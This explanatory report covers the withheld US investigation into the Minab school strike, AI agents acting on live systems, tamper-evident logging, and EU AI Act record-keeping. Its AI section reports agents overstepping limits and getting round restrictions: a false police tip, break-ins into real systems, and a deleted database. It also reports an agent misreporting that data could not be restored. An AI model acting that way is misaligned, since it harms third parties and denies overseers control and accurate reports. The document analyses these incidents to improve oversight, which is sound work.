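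The official has a reasonable point about independence, since the DIA supplied the data that labelled the school a military target, and an agency should not lead an investigation into its own mistake. But the third stage gathers evidence without assigning fault, and one source said it and the investigation could have gone ahead together. The sources' suspicion also has some basis. A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

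Congress asked repeatedly for the findings. On 13 July, 25 Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper in a letter published as U.S. Senate (2026). They requested four things within a week:

- the complete, unredacted investigation
- an unclassified version suitable for the public
- a plan to prevent another such strike
- a briefing

On 24 July Senator Kaine, one of the 25, sent Hegseth seven further questions (Kaine, 2026). He asked how analysts can formally report doubts about a target, what review follows, and why the school stayed on the list for years. He also asked who still had to sign off on the report. The questions are more about how the system works than about one target, so the Pentagon could probably answer many of them without revealing secrets.

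Trump told Fox News that month that he would have to speak to the generals about releasing the report, and said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), drawing on the same reporting, adds that it had been nearly finished for months. On 20 October, Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and the results would come out when the time was right, according to *Хегсет* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

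An election is not a security reason to withhold the report, since a satellite's capabilities are as sensitive after the vote as before it. But the report was still unpublished more than three weeks after the vote, so the election cannot have been the only obstacle.

### When secrecy is legitimate

A government at war has good reasons to keep targeting files classified, and Iran was still attacking American forces in November. The files can reveal how sharp the government's satellite images are, which informants it has, how it chooses weapons and what it may strike next. Investigators may also need to keep interviews private for a while so that witnesses do not adjust their accounts to match one another.

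Much of the information about the Minab strike needs less protection. Commercial satellites photographed the fence, and the school advertised itself online. The Pentagon could withhold the names of the tool and the analyst and still say that a note never reached the targeting database. Cohen's sources said the Pentagon and Central Command were restricting access to even basic planning information within the armed forces, using powers normally reserved for highly sensitive material.

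The main American rules on classification are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An official may classify information only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The order forbids classifying information, or keeping it classified, to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to avoid embarrassing a person or agency.

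This prohibition is hard to enforce because it depends on the official's purpose. A file can be embarrassing and still contain genuine secrets, and an official can cite the secrets without mentioning the embarrassment. Officials who break the order can face discipline, but the order gives outsiders no right to sue. They can instead request the records under the Freedom of Information Act and ask a judge to decide whether the records are properly classified. The judge may read them in private, though courts usually defer to the government on military matters. If only some passages are secret, the government must normally release the rest.

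Suing for damages would be even harder for families. US law generally bars claims against the government for injuries in foreign countries or from wartime combat. If a case can go ahead, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security.

The Supreme Court set out that privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three widows sued over the crash of a military aircraft that had been testing secret equipment. The Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report without any judge reading it. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment. A federal appeals court still refused to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that even ordinary details of the aircraft might have been sensitive when the government made its claim. The case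 shows why a judge should at least read a disputed record before accepting that it must stay secret.

### What the Pentagon released after Kunduz

The Pentagon has published this kind of investigation before. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Central Command released a redacted report in April 2016, less than seven months later, while the US was still fighting in Afghanistan.

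According to the report and an earlier military briefing, the crew had taken off early, without a full briefing and without loading the no-strike list, and the aircraft's data link then failed. They were looking for a different building and mistook the hospital for it. Before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, which had the hospital on its no-strike list but did not notice the match. As in Minab, someone had recorded that the building was protected, but the people approving the attack did not use the record.

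The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. Publication allowed MSF to see and dispute the military's account, but MSF continued to demand an independent inquiry. President Obama apologised to MSF within days, and the military made condolence payments of $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each injured.

The Minab strike differs from Kunduz in ways that could justify heavier redactions or some delay. Afghanistan's government was an ally, and MSF had staff and call records with which to challenge the official account, while Iran is an enemy in a continuing war. Investigators may also need longer to trace errors going back to 2013 than to reconstruct one night's flight. These differences do not explain why the Pentagon has published no summary at all, when the commander of US forces in Afghanistan gave the main findings on Kunduz at a briefing within two months.

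### What the families have been told

The families have learned more from Iranian officials and foreign journalists than from the United States. Minab's prosecutor told them in April that 155 of the 156 dead on the official list had been identified. The exception was Makan Nasiri, a first grader. Searchers had found a sweater and one shoe, and Makan's father, Siros, had looked through all the bodies in the morgue.

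The American government's public statements have not explained the strike. Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June that "mistakes are made". In July he said that old intelligence or an American error might have been responsible, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated. At a hearing in May, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the military had quickly acknowledged such mistakes in the past, even when it needed more time to work out how to prevent them.

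Shalev reported that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that in September the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and the mission made its finding without the American targeting files. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that a government that violates the laws of war must compensate the victims and prosecute those responsible where appropriate. The files could show whether commanders took reasonable precautions, which bears on both compensation and prosecution.

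## AI agents that act on live computer systems

An AI agent can take hundreds of steps on a live computer system without anybody approving each one, whereas a person probably made the final decision to strike the school in Minab. The people affected by an agent's actions may not know that a machine was involved. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. One model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, and the police learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later.

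### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running a test in which it had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open cases. The model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a murder listed on the site, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

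Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the submission in the website's tip records, labelled as spam. It had never reached the department, so detectives probably spent no time on it, but a more convincing tip might have got through.

Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reported that police complained Anthropic had not told them about the tip for months. The police also said technology companies must take "all appropriate steps necessary" to stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. Better log searches would help a company notice such an incident sooner. A fixed reporting deadline, which some incident-reporting laws impose for serious cases, would stop the company from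 waiting once it had noticed.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incidents into four categories. In three, Claude worked around a technical restriction or exploited a weakness. In the other, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude kept looking for a way to finish a task when it should have stopped. Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

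Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without this information outsiders cannot check whether the impact was minimal. The Philadelphia case is easier to check because the police described it publicly.

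Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut live web access in all its internal tests and added a new blocker (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Cutting access would have prevented the false tip. But the incidents came from internal use as well as tests (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*), and staff who use an agent for real work often need it to reach the web.

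### Logs that nobody had read

Anthropic had already found more serious incidents in its own logs that summer. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that this accident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and that the review found three incidents in which Claude had got into real outside systems.

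The logs, called transcripts, contain the commands an agent ran, the responses it received and the model's own commentary, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The affected organisations had not detected the activity themselves, so Anthropic's transcripts were the main evidence of it.

| Search | Records covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 141,006 test runs | Three incidents |
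| August 2026 | A batch that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| By 9 September 2026 | About 481 million transcripts | The same four, and nothing as serious |

The July search relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic noticed the omission only while compiling material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. By then the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

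Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company ran the largest search in two stages. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. Reading them at one a minute would take a person more than 75 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had little choice but to automate the review. However, a model may miss a mistake that it would make itself.

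The search also found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", but there may have been less serious ones. A false tip on a police form is much less serious than a break-in, but the police would still want to know about it.

It helps if someone other than the developer holds a copy of the logs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran its own cybersecurity tests on Claude Mythos 5 and published a report on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time but has since stopped. Because AISI ran the tests, it could report the problem without waiting for Anthropic to search its own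 files. METR, by contrast, reads Anthropic's transcripts by agreement and, unlike an air accident investigator, has no legal power to demand records.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code for its users. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin posted parts of his exchange with the agent on X.

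| Question | Agent's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did it delete the data? | Yes | The data were gone |
| Could Lemkin restore them? | No, a rollback would not work | He tried a rollback, and it worked |
| Why did it delete them? | It had "panicked" | None that could confirm this |

The agent correctly reported the deletion but wrongly said the data could not be recovered. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data that he could restore in a few minutes. An agent may answer a question about backups without checking anything. The reliable way to find out whether the data could be recovered was to look at the list of saved versions or try restoring one.

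Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Separating them is a better safeguard than the freeze, which was only an instruction typed into a chat. The agent still had permission to delete the database, and no control outside the model prevented it from doing so.

### Who decided?

Agents often act through a person's account or one shared by a whole team. Suppose that J. Moreno, who works at an invented shop, asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records, and it deletes old ones instead. The database might record only this:

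```
18 Jul 09:31:07  user j.moreno  DELETE  customers  4,112 records
```

Anybody reading this would conclude that Moreno had deleted the records. Horizon had the same defect when it put a subpostmaster's name on an entry that Fujitsu had inserted. But the shop's problem is harder, because several parties contributed to the deletion and none of them clearly chose it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the password and the service that carries out the request may all be different. The agent may also pass part of the work to another agent.

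They argue that a system should check permission each time an agent uses a tool, because holding a valid password does not establish that a person authorised this particular action. A useful log entry would record the facts needed for that check:

```
time         18 Jul 2026 09:31:07
instruction  J. Moreno, 09:12: "merge duplicate customers"
authority    account can edit and delete; task allows merging only
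delegation   J. Moreno > planning agent > database agent 3
tool call    delete customers with no order since 2024
result       4,112 records deleted
```

Now a reader can see that Moreno asked for something else, and that the account had more permissions than the task required. The mistake arose between the planning agent and the database agent, so an investigator would next want the message that passed between them. An entry should also include the model versions, as with any automated decision.

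The Philadelphia police had even less information than the shop's database administrator, because the agent came from outside and used a public form. One remedy is for agents to identify themselves. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its web requests cryptographically, so a website can confirm where they came from. A site could then reject tips from agents or put them in a separate queue. This works only for agents whose makers choose to have them sign requests, and a person can still copy an AI-written tip into the form by hand.

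### Who should keep the log

A July 2026 guide to managing AI agents, which grew out of an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore, divides the duties like this:

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| The agent's developer | Build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including rejected plans, and let users inspect what the agent did for them |
| The organisation deploying it | Adapt the logging to its own use, protect the logs from tampering, and set up monitoring and alerts |
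| Whoever runs the layer that coordinates several agents | Keep the records consistent across agents and organisations |

The duty to set up alerts matters most for logs that go unread. But dividing duties by role is less useful when one company has every role. Anthropic developed Claude, deployed it in its own tests and held the transcripts, so no customer or partner could notice what Anthropic had missed. These logging duties also don't let affected outsiders, such as the Philadelphia police, read the log.

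### What a model's reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and transcripts often include it, but this reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

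This experiment supports the claim that models often leave out an influence on their answer. That is narrower than The Record's summary of Anthropic's research, which says that a model's commentary is "rarely accurate". The models are now old, and newer ones may differ. Even so, an investigator cannot assume that a reason missing from the transcript did not affect the answer.

The cybersecurity incidents show a better way to use a model's written reasoning, which is to take a hypothesis from it and test that hypothesis with an experiment. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to this false description, which the model had believed. Anthropic's researchers tested this explanation by editing one transcript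 to make it clearer that the systems were real. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. So a mistaken belief was probably not the whole cause, at least in that case.

Anthropic published that transcript so that others could analyse it themselves. A model's reasoning can also count in its favour. In some of the incidents, Claude tried to stop the task, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence.

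### Stopping an agent

The person who gave an agent its task and the staff responsible for the system it is changing should both be able to stop it. An automatic monitor needs the same power, because both might be absent when something goes wrong, and an agent can delete thousands of records before anybody reads an alert. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that Anthropic introduced in August. When it detects that a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The monitor might not have caught the false tip, since that test involved real web pages from the start.

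An agent must not be able to disable the control that stops it. The Singapore guide recommends that developers build this control outside the model's own reasoning and include milder options, such as slowing or pausing the agent. It assigns responsibility for reversing damage, when necessary, to whoever controls the environment. Reversal needs planning, because if stopping an agent also locks the database, nobody can restore the records. The 737 MAX's cut-out switches similarly disabled the pilots' electric trim.

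A stop is an override, so it needs its own entries in a log that the agent cannot edit. For the invented shop, they might read:

```
09:31:09  monitor 2  STOP     bulk deletion outside task
09:31:09  database   STATE    4,112 of 6,050 records deleted
09:34:50  K. Osei    UNDO     4,112 records restored from backup
10:20:15  K. Osei    RESTART  agent may no longer delete; checked by J. Moreno
```

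The second line matters because an agent stopped halfway can leave a system in a worse state than if it had finished, for example if it has taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another. Restarts deserve at least as much scrutiny as stops, because staff may restart agents without checking what happened if the monitor often interrupts harmless work. Logging a name and a reason for each restart would let a manager see this happening.

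## Logs built to reveal tampering

The log of an emergency stop is little use if someone can rewrite it undetected. Even if an AI agent cannot reach the log, the company running the agent can still edit it. A tamper-evident log can expose even the company's edits. The method does not require AI and works the same way for a benefits office as for an AI agent.

### Hashes and chains

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data of any length. A given hash function always produces hashes of the same length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Anyone who runs the same function on the same data gets the same hash, but changing one character of the data produces a completely different one. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024) explains that finding two different inputs with the same hash is infeasible, and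 that SHA-256 has withstood more than 20 years of intense scrutiny.

In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Suppose the invented benefits office may stop a payment only when a match scores 0.90 or more. Household 6204 scores 0.61 but loses its payment anyway, and somebody later changes the score in the log to 0.91. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

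| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash after the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Household 6204: match score 0.61 (changed to 0.91) | 7c1e | 41d8 |
| 2 | Household 6204: payment suspended | b94a | 9f62 |
| 3 | Household 6204: letter sent | e305 | 03bb |

If the forger changes only the score, a checker who recalculates the first hash gets 41d8, while the log still lists 7c1e. Replacing 7c1e with 41d8 moves the mismatch to entry 2, because the program calculated that entry's hash, b94a, from 7c1e. But a forger who can edit the whole log can recalculate all three hashes in a fraction of a second, without needing a secret. The forged log then passes every check.

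Giving the latest hash to an outsider solves this problem. If the office had sent e305 to its auditors that night, the auditors could later see that the rewritten log ends in 03bb instead. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses the same precaution. Its chain exposes individual edits and deletions, but only a hash held elsewhere can expose a rewrite of the whole log by someone with privileged access.

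A mismatch shows that something has changed but not what. If the office sent a hash every night, the auditors could narrow the change down to one day, but they would need an older copy of the log to find the altered line. The office could still rewrite anything it had added since it sent the last hash.

### Choosing a witness

One outsider holding the hashes may not be enough to expose an operator who keeps two logs and shows one to the regulator and the other to the family, since each log would pass its own checks. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) suggests that readers compare the hashes they have received, or that the operator publish each hash where everyone can see it, such as in a newspaper.

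Some recent designs use a blockchain, a database copied across many computers so that old entries are very hard to change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes this for AI agents but lists timestamping services and public logs as alternatives. A blockchain is most useful when two organisations in a dispute never agreed on a witness. A benefits office or a hospital would rarely need a blockchain, because it already has a regulator that could store 32 bytes a day.

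### Checking one record in a million

A family may want to check that its copy of its own record matches the one the office logged at the time. With a hash chain, the office would have to send a hash for every later entry, which in a log of a million entries averages half a million hashes, or 16 megabytes.

A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The program hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. The office gives the root to the witness. Here is a tree for eight records, in which the family's is the third:

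```
                      root
               /                \
          H1234                  H5678*
         /     \                /     \
      H12*      H34          H56       H78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4*     H5   H6   H7   H8
```

The office sends the family its record and the three hashes marked with an asterisk. The family's software then does the following:

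1. It hashes the family's record to get H3.
2. It combines H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. It combines H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. It combines H1234 with H5678 to get the root, and compares this with the root the witness holds.

If the two roots match, the record was in the log, unchanged, when the witness received the root. The family can confirm this without seeing any other household's record. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels of pairing holds up to 1,048,576 records, so a log of one million entries needs a proof of 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, about as much data as 100 words of plain text.

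One of those hashes belongs to a neighbouring record, whose contents the family might be able to guess. If records contain only a household number and a score between 0.00 and 1.00, a computer can quickly try every combination until one produces that hash. The office can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it, and giving each family only its own salt.

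The proof also does not show that the office has handed over every record about the family. Crosby and Wallach dealt with this by labelling each branch of the tree with a summary of its contents. In a bank's log, the label could be the largest payment in that branch. An auditor looking for payments over £10,000 could then skip a branch labelled £900 without missing any. A benefits office could label branches with household numbers so that a family could confirm its list was complete. The office would have to disguise the numbers to protect other households' privacy.

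### From electronic wallets to website certificates

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect the log of a machine that an attacker might take over, such as an electronic wallet. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer. After using the key to authenticate a log entry, the machine hashes it to make the next key and destroys the old one. An attacker who takes over the machine finds only the current key and cannot work backwards to the earlier keys needed to forge past entries.

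Schneier and Kelsey's scheme cannot protect anything the machine writes after an attacker takes control of it. The attacker can also delete the log, although the trusted computer will detect the gap. To prevent deletion, Schneier and Kelsey recommended a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

Some designs for tamper-evident logs assume that the machine keeping the log starts out honest. Crosby and Wallach assumed that the operator might be dishonest from the beginning, which is closer to the situation of a family suing the company that keeps the log. They used a Merkle tree to make checking efficient. In a log of 80 million events, their prototype could prove that an event was present with about 3 kilobytes of data, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. They also stressed that somebody has to do the checking, because an operator who knows that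 nobody will ever check a particular hash can alter the entries it covers without being detected.

Certificate Transparency applies these ideas to the whole web. A website's certificate is a file in which a company or non-profit, called a certificate authority, vouches that an encryption key belongs to that site. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers responded by designing public logs, built as Merkle trees, in which site owners can look for certificates they never requested. Some companies monitor the logs for site owners. According to *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again*, one of these companies, SSLMate, keeps a 51-terabyte database of every log's contents, which its founder used to investigate faulty certificates.

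Many of these logs now hold over two billion certificates each, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that the older logs at Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, cost almost $1 million a year. The first log with a newer design costs about $10,000 a year. The older logs could accept a certificate immediately and commit to adding it within 24 hours, but several important logs missed that deadline. The newer logs add the certificate before they reply.

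Certificate Transparency has two advantages that most logs lack. Certificates are meant to be public, so anyone can read the log. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari also reject a certificate without evidence that it was logged, so a certificate authority gains little by leaving one out of the log. A benefits office's log is private, and the office's payments program would normally stop a payment even if no one had logged the decision.

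### Two designs from 2026

Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version of their audit trail for language models. One component records training runs, another records requests to the finished model, and a command-line tool records the approvals and waivers that managers enter. All three write to a single hash-chained file. A checking program recalculates the chain and reports the first entry that does not match.

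The prototype does not send hashes to an outside party, though the paper suggests this as a stronger option. The omission matters more than the paper implies. A chain with its last ten entries cut off is still valid, so a checker without an outside hash would not notice the cut, even though the paper states that recalculating the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log.

The researchers showed that developers can add the trail to common software with a few lines of code. They called the extra computation modest but published no measurements of it. They did not test the log against attacks or observe auditors using it, and their example cases were hypothetical. The prototype does not keep the data it stores confidential.

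*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that chains an AI agent's actions together and groups them into batches, each with its own Merkle tree. The recorder combines each tree's root with the hash from the previous batch and places the result on a public blockchain. A missing batch therefore leaves a visible break. The contents of each action are encrypted with a separate key and kept off the blockchain, so an operator can give an investigator the keys to three actions out of a thousand. However, an investigator who obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it.

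To test the recorder, they tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often each version of the design detected the change:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
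| Substituting a different history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not reveal changes to the final entry, because no later entry depended on it. The last row shows a larger version of the benefits office's forgery, in which the history is replaced. The replacement is internally consistent, so only comparing it with a hash kept outside the log can reveal the forgery.

Recording an action in the tamper-evident log took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Neither difference would matter much to an agent whose actions involve reading files or calling other services. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected that the blockchain cost for 100,000 actions in batches of 100 would be $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Larger batches cost less but leave entries unprotected for longer. At one action per second,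 a batch of 100 leaves the oldest entry exposed for about 100 seconds, and a batch of 1,000 for about 17 minutes.

These results come mostly from simulated agents. The only real data were 38 actions by a coding agent, which the researchers used to check the recorder's speed. They did not compare the blockchain with a timestamping service or any other witness, so the tests show that an outside hash is necessary but not that it has to be on a blockchain. The researchers also wrote the test incidents and the investigators' questions, and no independent investigator tried the recorder on a real case.

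### False entries and missing ones

A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones. It would have preserved HMRC's record of a cancelled flight as a departure, and any transaction that Fujitsu inserted under a subpostmaster's name. Requiring each person or program to sign entries with its own cryptographic key would help with transactions inserted under someone else's name, as long as nobody else could use the key. To catch an error like HMRC's, somebody has to compare the log with another source, such as HMRC's payroll data.

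An event that the system never logs leaves no gap in the hash chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain flagged none of them, but a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that their recorder protects the events it receives but cannot guarantee that it receives every event.

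The simplest way to detect missing log entries is to compare the log with a count kept elsewhere. If a benefits office logs 400 suspensions in a week but its bank records 403 stopped payments, three entries are missing. This works only if the bank keeps its own count, since an office that supplied both figures could make them agree.

The office could also put a receipt in each letter, with the entry's number and hash. A household with a receipt could ask the office to prove that the entry is in the tree, which the office could not do if it had dropped the entry. But a household that never got a letter would have no receipt.

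Under a stricter approach modeled on the browsers' rule, the payments program would not suspend a payment until it had received proof that the decision was in the log. An emergency system would need an exception, because a nurse should not have to wait for a log server before opening a drug cabinet. Bindschaedler and colleagues have suggested but not built a related measure for agents, in which special hardware would confirm that every action passes through an unmodified recorder.

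### Permanence and the right to deletion

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances and requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. Exceptions include data needed for legal claims. A log that nobody can alter conflicts with this law if it contains names, travel histories or medical details.

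The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026. The guidelines do not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to delete data. They advise organisations to keep personal data off the blockchain and to consider another tool if they do not need a blockchain's strong protection against changes.

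The EDPB treats a hash of personal data as personal data too, and considers an ordinary hash without a salt or secret key generally inadequate for a public blockchain. With a good salt, however, an organisation can come close to real deletion. If the benefits office erases household 6204's record and its salt, nobody should be able to link the remaining hash to the family. The hash stays in the tree, so other families' proofs still work.

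*aiAuthZ* applies a similar idea to agents' logs. It erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and the outcome of each decision, and it adds an entry recording the erasure. In the Agent Flight Recorder, however, destroying the key to a single action does not make its record unreadable, because anyone with the key to the batch can recalculate the destroyed key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their method of erasure satisfies the GDPR.

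Correcting a mistake is easier than deleting it. The EDPB accepts that a later entry can in some cases cancel an earlier one, though both stay visible. This suits an audit trail because an investigator needs to know what the office believed when it stopped the payment.

Deletion also gives a dishonest operator an excuse to remove embarrassing entries. Crosby and Wallach's labels offer some protection. If the office must keep every disputed case, it can label the branches that contain one and prove that it deleted only from the others. The proof depends on someone having labelled the disputed cases correctly.

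Data on a permanent public record may outlast the cryptography protecting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reports that researchers at the two companies found weaknesses in cryptography used on the internet. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that a system behind some privacy apps is open to attack with today's computers, but that the foundation considers the Ethereum blockchain itself safe. The EDPB recommends having an emergency plan for changing algorithms. For a log, the plan could be to rehash all old entries with a newer function and give the result to the witness before the old function fails. But nobody can take back encrypted personal data that others have already copied from a public blockchain.

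A family that keeps its own copy of the record, the salt and the 20 hashes can prove what the office logged even after the office has lawfully erased its copy, provided the witness still has the root. The office would have to send all of these with its first letter, because few families would think to ask for a salt before the retention period ended.

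## European rules on logs, human override and access to evidence

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies and public bodies will have to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months. Regulators can ask for those logs, but the Act gives the people harmed no right to read them. An amendment moved the start of the main duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028. A separate EU law on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026, gives injured people a way to get evidence through the courts.

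### Which systems the Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and emergency calls. AI used as a safety component in some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also count as high-risk. The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act would not cover Horizon or the Vanderbilt drug cabinet, because neither contains AI. Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own safety laws.

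The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), applies whatever type of organisation does the work, so a contractor's targeting software is exempt too. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which is a good legal reason for the exclusion. But the records of a European army's targeting system would then depend entirely on national and military rules. The Act would apply if the police used the same system.

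### What a log must contain

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current rules. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must cover events that help identify risks and major modifications, and that help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use.

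Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, as the AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out, the Act does not specify what data to record. This is understandable, since a hiring program and a medical scanner need different logs, but it lets the provider decide which records an investigator will later have.

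Article 12 does not require a tamper-evident log. Article 15 requires systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to change how the systems work, but this requirement would not stop a company from editing its own records.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Both were drafts in 2025, and in July 2026 EU lawmakers were still citing late standards as a reason for delay. Providers do not have to follow a standard, but if they follow one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, regulators presume that they comply with the rules it covers.

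### An override that leaves no trace

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These overseers must be able to ignore, override or reverse the system's output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, which researchers studied in Allegheny County. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

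Neither Article 12 nor Article 14 expressly requires the system to log an override. Suppose an invented ambulance service uses an AI program to rank emergency calls from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Its log might read:

```
03 Mar 2028  02:14:09  triage v5.1  OUTPUT  call 1042: priority 2
03 Mar 2028  02:15:40  dispatch     ACTION  call 1042: queued as priority 4
03 Mar 2028  02:58:12  dispatch     ACTION  call 1042: ambulance arrives
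```

Somebody may have overridden the program between the first and second lines of the log, or a fault in the dispatch software may have changed the number. The log doesn't show which, and the family's claim could depend on it. A regulator could reasonably argue that Article 12 covers overrides because they are relevant to monitoring the system, but an explicit rule requiring a name, a time and a reason would have been clearer.

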